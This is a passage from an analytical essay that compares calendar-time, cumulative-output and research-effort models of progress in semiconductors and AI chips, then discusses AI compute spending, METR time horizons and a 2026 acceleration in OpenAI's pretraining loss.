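Output growth slowed before the decline in costs did and before Intel's schedule slipped. The financial crisis cut wafer shipments in 2008 and 2009, and they were hardly higher in 2013 than in 2007. But there is no sign of a link between output and progress over shorter periods. Intel's schedule slipped while shipments were growing again, and TSMC made rapid progress while they were flat. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* (2025) shows that shipments peaked at 14.7 billion square inches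 in 2022 and fell by a sixth over the next two years.

Growth in semiconductor revenue, a rough guide to what firms could afford to invest, slowed even earlier. Revenue had grown by about 14% a year from 1968 to 2004, but Gartner (2006) puts it at $223 billion in 2000 and $235 billion in 2005, or growth of 1% a year. It reached $556 billion in 2021, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data cited by Surf Wiki, so growth recovered only to about 5.5% a year from 2005 to 2021. Yet new generations kept arriving every two years even when revenue growth was slowest.

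Research spending apparently didn't fall with revenue, since Bloom and colleagues found that it grew by an average of 6.8% a year. Factories also got much more expensive. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a leading-edge plant at $20 billion to $30 billion.

### What each model would have forecast from 2005

Moore's figures imply that the industry made about 2.2 billion billion transistors in 2004. Motherboard's *When Transistors Cost a Buck Apiece* reports analyst Dan Hutcheson's estimate of 250 billion billion for 2014. Yearly output therefore grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.47 per year, down from 0.58 in the earlier record, and cumulative output rose about 140-fold.

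With an exponent of 0.849, the cumulative-output model predicts a 66-fold fall in price, while the calendar-time model predicts a 145-fold fall. Revenue in 2014 was between its 2005 and 2021 levels, so the actual fall in price was between 45-fold and 106-fold before adjusting for inflation.

This seems to favor the cumulative-output model, but only weakly, because the average price is itself calculated from output. The result also lies mostly within the calendar-time model's range of error, which ran from 46-fold to 460-fold.

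Measuring cumulative output by silicon area avoids the circularity. Revenue per unit of area stayed roughly constant up to 2004, so area must have grown about as fast as revenue, at a logarithmic rate of 0.13 a year. Dividing 2004 shipments of about 6.3 billion square inches by this rate gives a cumulative area of about 48 billion. The industry shipped another 221 billion from 2005 to 2025, raising the cumulative total 5.6-fold. If density had been doubling every two years before 2005, the learning exponent for area is 0.347/0.13 = 2.67, and the model predicts that density would rise by a factor of 5.6^2.67, or about 100, from 2004 to 2025.

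A forecaster in 2005 also had to choose which period's trend to extrapolate, because density had doubled roughly every two years since the mid-1990s and every three years before that.

| Model | Gain by 2025 from a two-year doubling | Gain by 2025 from a three-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-time | 1,450-fold | 128-fold |
| Cumulative-output, measured in silicon area | 99-fold | 21-fold |
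| Research-effort, effort still growing 6.8% a year | 1,450-fold | 128-fold |
| Research-effort, effort frozen in 2004 | 92-fold | 20-fold |

If the price of processed silicon had stayed constant, as it had for decades, these forecasts would also apply to the fall in cost per transistor. TSMC's published density actually rose 143-fold, but its estimated cost per transistor fell less than 10-fold.

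Cumulative output forecasts density better than calendar time when extrapolating from a two-year doubling, but worse when extrapolating from a three-year doubling. The output forecast is also sensitive to how fast area was growing before 2005. If area was growing at 0.235 a year, the rate implied by transistor counts and a two-year doubling, the forecast drops from 99-fold to 27-fold.

Every cost forecast is too optimistic, by a factor of between two and about 150. Accounting for slower output growth brings the forecast closer to what happened but can't explain the whole slowdown. The rest comes from the wafer price, which rose 15-fold.

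### Which slowed which?

Slower output could have slowed progress by leaving firms with too few sales to pay for new processes. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, gave up on its 7-nanometre process in 2018. It said demand for the 14/16-nanometre generation had been half that for 28 nanometres, and that demand for 7 nanometres might halve again. This is good evidence that sales matter, but GlobalFoundries was responding to expected sales, not to its past production, which is what Wright's law is based on.

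Causation could also run the other way, with slower progress reducing shipments, because people have less reason to replace a computer when the new one is barely faster. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were keeping PCs for five or six years, up from four.

Physical limits best explain why clock speeds stalled. Wafer shipments grew by 20% in 2006, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments see growth for fifth consecutive year*, and research effort was also rising, but clock speeds didn't recover. All three models failed for clock speeds because each assumes that more of its input, whether time, cumulative output or research effort, keeps producing gains.

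Physical limits probably explain much of the rise in wafer prices too. Finer patterns need more elaborate equipment, and a single lithography machine can now cost $200 million. A research-effort model can account for this with a higher β (the rate at which progress gets harder), but that means changing β after seeing the result. Physical limits explain density less well, since it kept growing at close to its pre-1995 pace until 2022.

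### The shared roadmap

A new generation of chips needs lithography machines, masks, materials and design software from different companies to work together, so a toolmaker that finishes a year early has nobody to sell to. In the early 1990s the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a common schedule, partly to help US chipmakers compete by speeding up new technology. This schedule grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what firms around the world would need and when.

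The interval between generations then shortened from three years to two in the mid-1990s, which Flamm attributes to coordination among firms. If that's right, the roadmap was partly a self-fulfilling forecast. Progress followed the calendar because firms had agreed on dates, and its pace could change when they changed their plans. A forecaster who relied on the older three-year trend would have missed the mid-1990s change.

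The roadmap may not be the only reason progress sped up. Intel was about three years behind the leading memory makers in 1991, and it adopted a two-year cycle to catch up, which it did in 1997. Part of its faster progress came from copying existing processes.

Firms don't always keep to a shared schedule, as the planned 450-millimetre wafers show. The last official roadmap, in 2012, was incomplete, and Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. Transistor costs also became a problem at about that time. The end of coordination may have slowed progress, or firms may have left because they could no longer meet the dates.

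TSMC's record since then supports the second explanation, because it has launched a new generation every two or three years without the shared roadmap. But the gain in density has ranged from 23% to 89% per generation since 2011, so regular launches don't guarantee steady progress in transistors.

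## AI chips and compute forecasts, 2020 to 2026

Forecasts of AI progress usually need an estimate of how much computation developers will be able to afford. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one for a widely read draft report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years and eventually level off, and made separate assumptions about spending and better algorithms. The hardware part was therefore a calendar-time model with a ceiling. It gave the same amount of computation per dollar in 2030 however much developers spent on chips.

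Later measurements of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, were close to this. Price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years across all models, every 2.07 years for models common in machine-learning research, and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones. Over ten years those rates give gains of 16-fold, 28-fold and 10-fold, so the choice of chips can change the forecast by a factor of almost three.

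### Hardware gains and growth in spending

Recent AI chips have improved somewhat faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys around 37 times as much computing. That is a gain of 49% a year over nine years (a logarithmic rate of 0.40), or a doubling every 21 months.

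This rate comes from only two chips, and starting with the P100 makes progress look faster because Nvidia added special circuits for matrix arithmetic, the bulk of AI work, in the next generation. If TSMC's estimated cost per transistor fell by only 9% a year from 2011 to 2022, most of the gain can't have come from cheaper transistors. Chip design must have contributed a lot, and designers may not find another change as useful as the matrix circuits.

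Total AI computing capacity has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that installed capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, doubling roughly every seven months. It also estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in installed capacity will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

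There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch doesn't find them statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since the sales data ran only to July 2026 and included none of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that those chips brought in $20 billion in the following quarter.

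Hardware and spending contribute to this growth separately, because

new capacity = dollars spent × price-performance.

If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.5-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for 44% of the growth and more spending for 56%, though this split is rough because the two rates cover different years. Because much of the growth comes from spending, forecasters shouldn't extend the 2.5-fold trend as if it were a kind of Moore's law. If spending stayed flat and hardware kept improving at its old pace, new capacity would double every 21 months instead of every nine.

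A similar split appears in the largest AI computer systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 of them from 2019 to 2025, an estimated 10–20% of all such capacity. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Chips also became more expensive, so price-performance grew more slowly than performance per chip.

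### A new product or a sliver of an old one?

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, with about 93% of it coming from data centres. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

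The AI chip boom might allow a test of Wright's law that the smooth transistor record did not. Demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and a sudden fall in chip prices didn't cause the jump. The boom somewhat resembles wartime aircraft orders, although decades of cheaper computing had made ChatGPT possible. If cumulative output lowers cost, AI hardware should have improved faster as output surged, and should improve more slowly when the surge ends.

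The size of the expected change depends on what counts as past output. Suppose AI chips count as a new product. The installed total was tiny before the boom and now grows at a logarithmic rate of ln 3.3, or 1.19 a year. Sahal's identity then gives a learning exponent of 0.40/1.19, or about 0.34, which is a learning rate of 21%. That rate happens to match the old aircraft rule, but it is only derived from the ratio of two trends measured over different years. If capacity grew more slowly before 2022, the exponent for the whole period would be higher.

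Suppose instead that AI chips share the learning curve of all transistors. A rough calculation suggests they add little to it. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would correspond to about 11 million chips a year. Chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, have about 208 billion transistors each, for a total of some 2.2 billion billion. The memory packaged with the chips might add ten times as many. The whole industry made about 250 billion billion transistors in 2014. If yearly output has grown only tenfold since then, AI chips and their memory make up about 1% of it. The true share is probably much lower.

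If that 1% doubled every year for five years while the output of all other transistors grew at 0.47 a year, the rate from 2004 to 2014, cumulative output would end up about 1% higher than if AI chips had grown only as fast as the rest. With the transistor exponent of 0.849, transistors would then be about 1% cheaper. Even if AI chips started with 10% of all output, transistors would be only about 8% cheaper.

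The table gives the gain in price-performance over five years under each assumption, with all other chip production continuing as before.

| Sales of AI chips | Calendar-time model | Cumulative output, AI chips as a new product | Cumulative output, all transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year | 7.4-fold | 7.4-fold | about 7.4-fold |
| Yearly additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 7.4-fold | 5.1-fold | about 7.4-fold |
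| Yearly additions stay frozen | 7.4-fold | 1.9-fold | about 7.4-fold |

The AI chip boom can test Wright's law only if AI chips are treated as a new product with its own cumulative output. If they are counted with all other chips, and price-performance stays on trend after AI chip sales level off, a defender of the law can reply that AI chips were always a small part of the total.

The apparent size of the AI boom also depends on whether it is measured by silicon area or revenue. Eleven million chips with about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon each would account for only 0.2% of the wafer area shipped in 2025, not counting memory or faulty chips. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia's data-centre business alone has annual revenue of $430 billion, about three quarters of the entire semiconductor industry's revenue in 2021. The boom is therefore very large if progress comes from research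 funded by revenue, but barely noticeable if it comes from engineers learning as they process wafers.

Counting wafers from each manufacturing process separately seems best for questions about yield. AI chips take up a large share of production on the most advanced processes, and the memory-chip records suggest that experience with one generation helps little with the next. But these counts would mostly show how quickly a given process matures, not whether the AI boom brings the next process sooner, which matters more for a ten-year forecast.

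Timing also makes the effect of the extra money hard to measure. Epoch's series for the price-performance of chips that customers bought starts in 2023, when the surge had already begun, so it contains no earlier pace for comparison. New manufacturing methods also take a long time to develop. In 1986, researchers demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. If the extra money has gone into ideas at a similarly early stage, its effect won't show up for many years.

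### Prices in a shortage

Revenue is a poor measure of output when supply is short, because extra demand raises prices and revenue can double without any increase in production. Some of Nvidia's growth clearly involves more hardware, since its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But higher component prices would also increase that figure.

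Prices are also a poor guide to cost. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, so its products sold on average for almost four times what they cost to make and deliver. If competition cut the margin to 50%, prices would halve and price-performance would double with no change in technology.

Smaller changes in margin also matter. Nvidia's margin rose by 1.4 percentage points from 73.4% a year earlier, which would mean 5.6% higher prices if costs were unchanged. Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter. At constant prices, that would require costs to rise by about 13%. Shilov reports that rising costs have already led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. A study that treated price as cost would miss a cost increase while Nvidia absorbed it, then record a sudden jump when Nvidia passed it on.

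Average price-performance also depends on which chips customers buy. Google's TPU v6e has the best price-performance in Epoch's figures, but most spending goes to Nvidia chips, which carry higher margins. If customers moved from Nvidia to Google, the average would improve without any improvement in either company's chips.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip output also rely partly on revenue and prices, because most companies don't publish how many chips they ship. Dividing known revenue by too low a price gives too many chips, and vice versa. Errors in the price therefore link low prices to high output, which is the pattern Wright's law predicts. Moore's average transistor price had a similar flaw. A serious test would need unit counts and production costs from the manufacturers.

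### If spending levels off after 2028

AI spending can't keep growing at this pace for long, and Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Forecasters have argued online about what would happen to hardware if spending levelled off after 2028. One forecast of slower AI progress from 2030 to 2050 assumed that price-performance would keep improving. A critic called this inconsistent, arguing that better chips require growing research budgets and that a plateau in chip sales would stop those budgets from growing. Gains in hardware efficiency would then fall "to near zero".

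The forecaster defended the trend in computing per dollar as an anchor for forecasts, arguing that it had continued even though transistor counts per chip had mostly stopped following Moore's law. It had also continued in the past when nobody could reliably say what would sustain it next. The next gains might come from packaging chips more closely together, which makes the rest of the data centre cheaper. The forecaster also thought that spending would probably keep growing for some years as more people adopted AI, and that research funded during the boom might produce results in the 2030s.

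Another participant forecast that price-performance would grow about 1.4-fold a year, not far below the recent rate, by multiplying growth in performance per unit of chip area by growth in the area a dollar buys. With the number format held constant, performance per area had grown about 1.35-fold a year, the product of about 1.25-fold from transistor density and 1.1-fold from Nvidia's designs. The participant expected it to grow 1.25-fold a year until 2045. The participant also expected the area a dollar buys to grow about 1.1-fold a year, thanks to cheaper manufacturing and a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin shrinks.

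The critic replied that the 1.25 for density resulted from exponentially growing investment, and that AI chips would supply most of the money in future, but conceded that sales of phones and other devices might be enough to keep transistor research growing.

The fourfold gain from margins also looks too large for a whole data centre. A gigawatt of capacity cost about $50 billion, according to figures quoted during the exchange, and $22 billion of that went to Nvidia for GPUs and related parts. If Nvidia charged a quarter as much, the total would fall to $33.5 billion, so a dollar would buy about 1.5 times as much computing instead of four times.

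The research-effort model can put numbers on the main disagreement. The figures from Bloom and colleagues put β, the rate at which progress gets harder, at about 0.2 for transistor counts. If it is the same for price-performance, which now improves at 0.40 a year, ten years of flat research give

(1 + 0.2 × 0.40 × 10)^5 ≈ 19-fold.

The calendar trend gives 55-fold. At the end of the decade, price-performance would still be improving by 25% a year.

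The critic could argue that research on AI chips must grow much faster than research on transistors did. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57% in the year to October 2026. If research effort must grow that fast to keep price-performance on trend, β is about 1.1, and ten years of constant research effort would give only a 4.6-fold gain, with progress slowing to about 7.5% a year by the end. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because one company's expenses during a boom are a bad measure of the industry's research, as the Intel-only count showed for transistors.

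"Near zero" is therefore too strong even with a very high β. A flat budget still pays for as much research every year as in the best year so far, and rising difficulty reduces the gains only gradually. But the critic is right that anyone who assumes spending will plateau should also expect slower hardware progress, unless phones and other products make up the difference. The calendar trend overstates the ten-year gain about threefold on the first set of numbers and about twelvefold on the second.

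### Years or effective compute

The same argument arose over forecasts of AI capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

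In December 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which relates time horizons to effective compute instead of years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute grows steadily, the two approaches give the same trend line, for the same reason that Moore's law and Wright's law do.

Forecasts based on calendar time and forecasts based on effective compute diverge when the growth rate of effective compute changes. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every seven months, but effective compute starts taking twice as long to double because spending has levelled off. Over the next four years, the calendar forecast predicts a 116-fold increase in time horizons. The compute forecast predicts a doubling every 14 months, which gives an 11-fold increase.

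A commenter on the model thought that effective compute was slightly the wrong variable to forecast with. The commenter wrote that a straight line over calendar time would forecast better until investment stopped entirely or AI massively sped up research, either of which would take progress off the trend. As evidence, the commenter had the AI model Claude plot Moore's law up to 2010 against the semiconductor industry's revenue and investment. Yearly spending fitted poorly, cumulative investment fitted much better, and calendar time fitted slightly better still. Shifting the investment figures by three years to allow for research time made no important difference.

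The comparison is interesting but weak evidence. Yearly spending swings with the business cycle, so it fits worse than any smooth variable, as yearly output did in Goddard's formula. Cumulative investment and calendar time are both smooth, so a slightly better fit for one is little evidence that it is the cause. The commenter also expected cumulative investment to fit best if the record continued past 2010, but attributed this to firms investing less because Moore's law was failing.

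Someone replied by asking why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive one would break it. The answer was a guess that much of the work has to happen in sequence, so the calendar predicts progress surprisingly well. Other effects push progress above or below the trend, but they usually roughly cancel out unless they are very large.

That would explain why only massive changes break the trend, but it is a guess. The balance held for chips in the past, but it may not hold if AI spending plateaus.

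The discussion also showed that each doubling of cumulative investment brought more doublings of performance over time, although one would expect fewer as the easy improvements ran out. This may be because chip revenue stalled after 2000, so cumulative investment took longer to double and performance had more time to improve during each doubling. The pattern is evidence against investment as the sole cause, although research spending grew faster than revenue in those years and might explain the steady progress.

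Another reply held that chips are a poor guide to time horizons. Output is a natural variable for forecasting chips because production gets cheaper with practice, but a model's ability depends on how much computation and data went into training it, so AI forecasts should use the scale of those inputs. That is reasonable, since developers can choose to train a larger model this year and see the result within months. But effective compute includes algorithmic progress, which depends on research, and a forecaster still needs a variable to predict that progress.

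A straight line over calendar time does not fit the recent record well. Extending the seven-month trend from 2024 would have underestimated the pace of progress by half. Effective compute fits better only if its growth sped up at the same time, or if a new training method made each unit of it more useful.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

A sharper break has since appeared in pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. To calculate the loss, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, is better.

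*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, now at METR, and Denain (2026) measured how fast these losses fell by fitting two straight lines to them by release date, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the later rate of decline in loss is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how METR fits the trend.

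Some of the break may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a concern that the data don't correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, though that change came with GPT-4o, long before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. According to the blog, this probably doesn't explain the break.

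Time passes at a constant rate, so if the break is real, some other input must have changed. Steady growth in computation wouldn't explain it. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the curve should have flattened.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, during which its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply all of this within months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

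On this account, both slopes are misleading. Loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. The average over the four years is 0.047 a year, about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the later one. A forecaster who extended the 2026 slope would mistake the release of a backlog for a permanent speed-up.

Anthropic's data give this some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If an advance had sped up the whole field, Anthropic's curve would probably have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's.

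Better training data are another possible explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that model research also made it possible to use more computation. The experiment stops before the 2026 break, but it shows how much progress a plot against training computation alone would miss.

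AI systems may also have done more of the research, which would make the thought experiment about faster researchers real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did up to October 2025, and attributes most of the speedup to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

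nostalgebraist, writing in late 2026, doubts that AI help is the explanation. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, could have caused both changes if Anthropic simply adopted it later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the earlier one.

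Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour probably caused most of the speed-up in progress, but points out that if it contributed less, each unit of research effort has produced more than expected. If AI labour is the cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, until a shortage of computation for experiments holds it back, but if reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, the new pace may continue without further acceleration.

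None of this fully explains the pretraining break, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and hardly affects the loss. Techkoll reports that capability indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long chains of output to solve a problem, which raises test scores without changing the loss much. The choice of what to measure can therefore matter as much as the choice between years and inputs. Epoch AI found a similar disagreement among four measures of capability, one of which showed no acceleration.

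Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computation used to train each model. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs would explain the break. If they fell well below it, OpenAI must have found better data or methods, and the next question would be how much research that took and whether people or AI systems did it.
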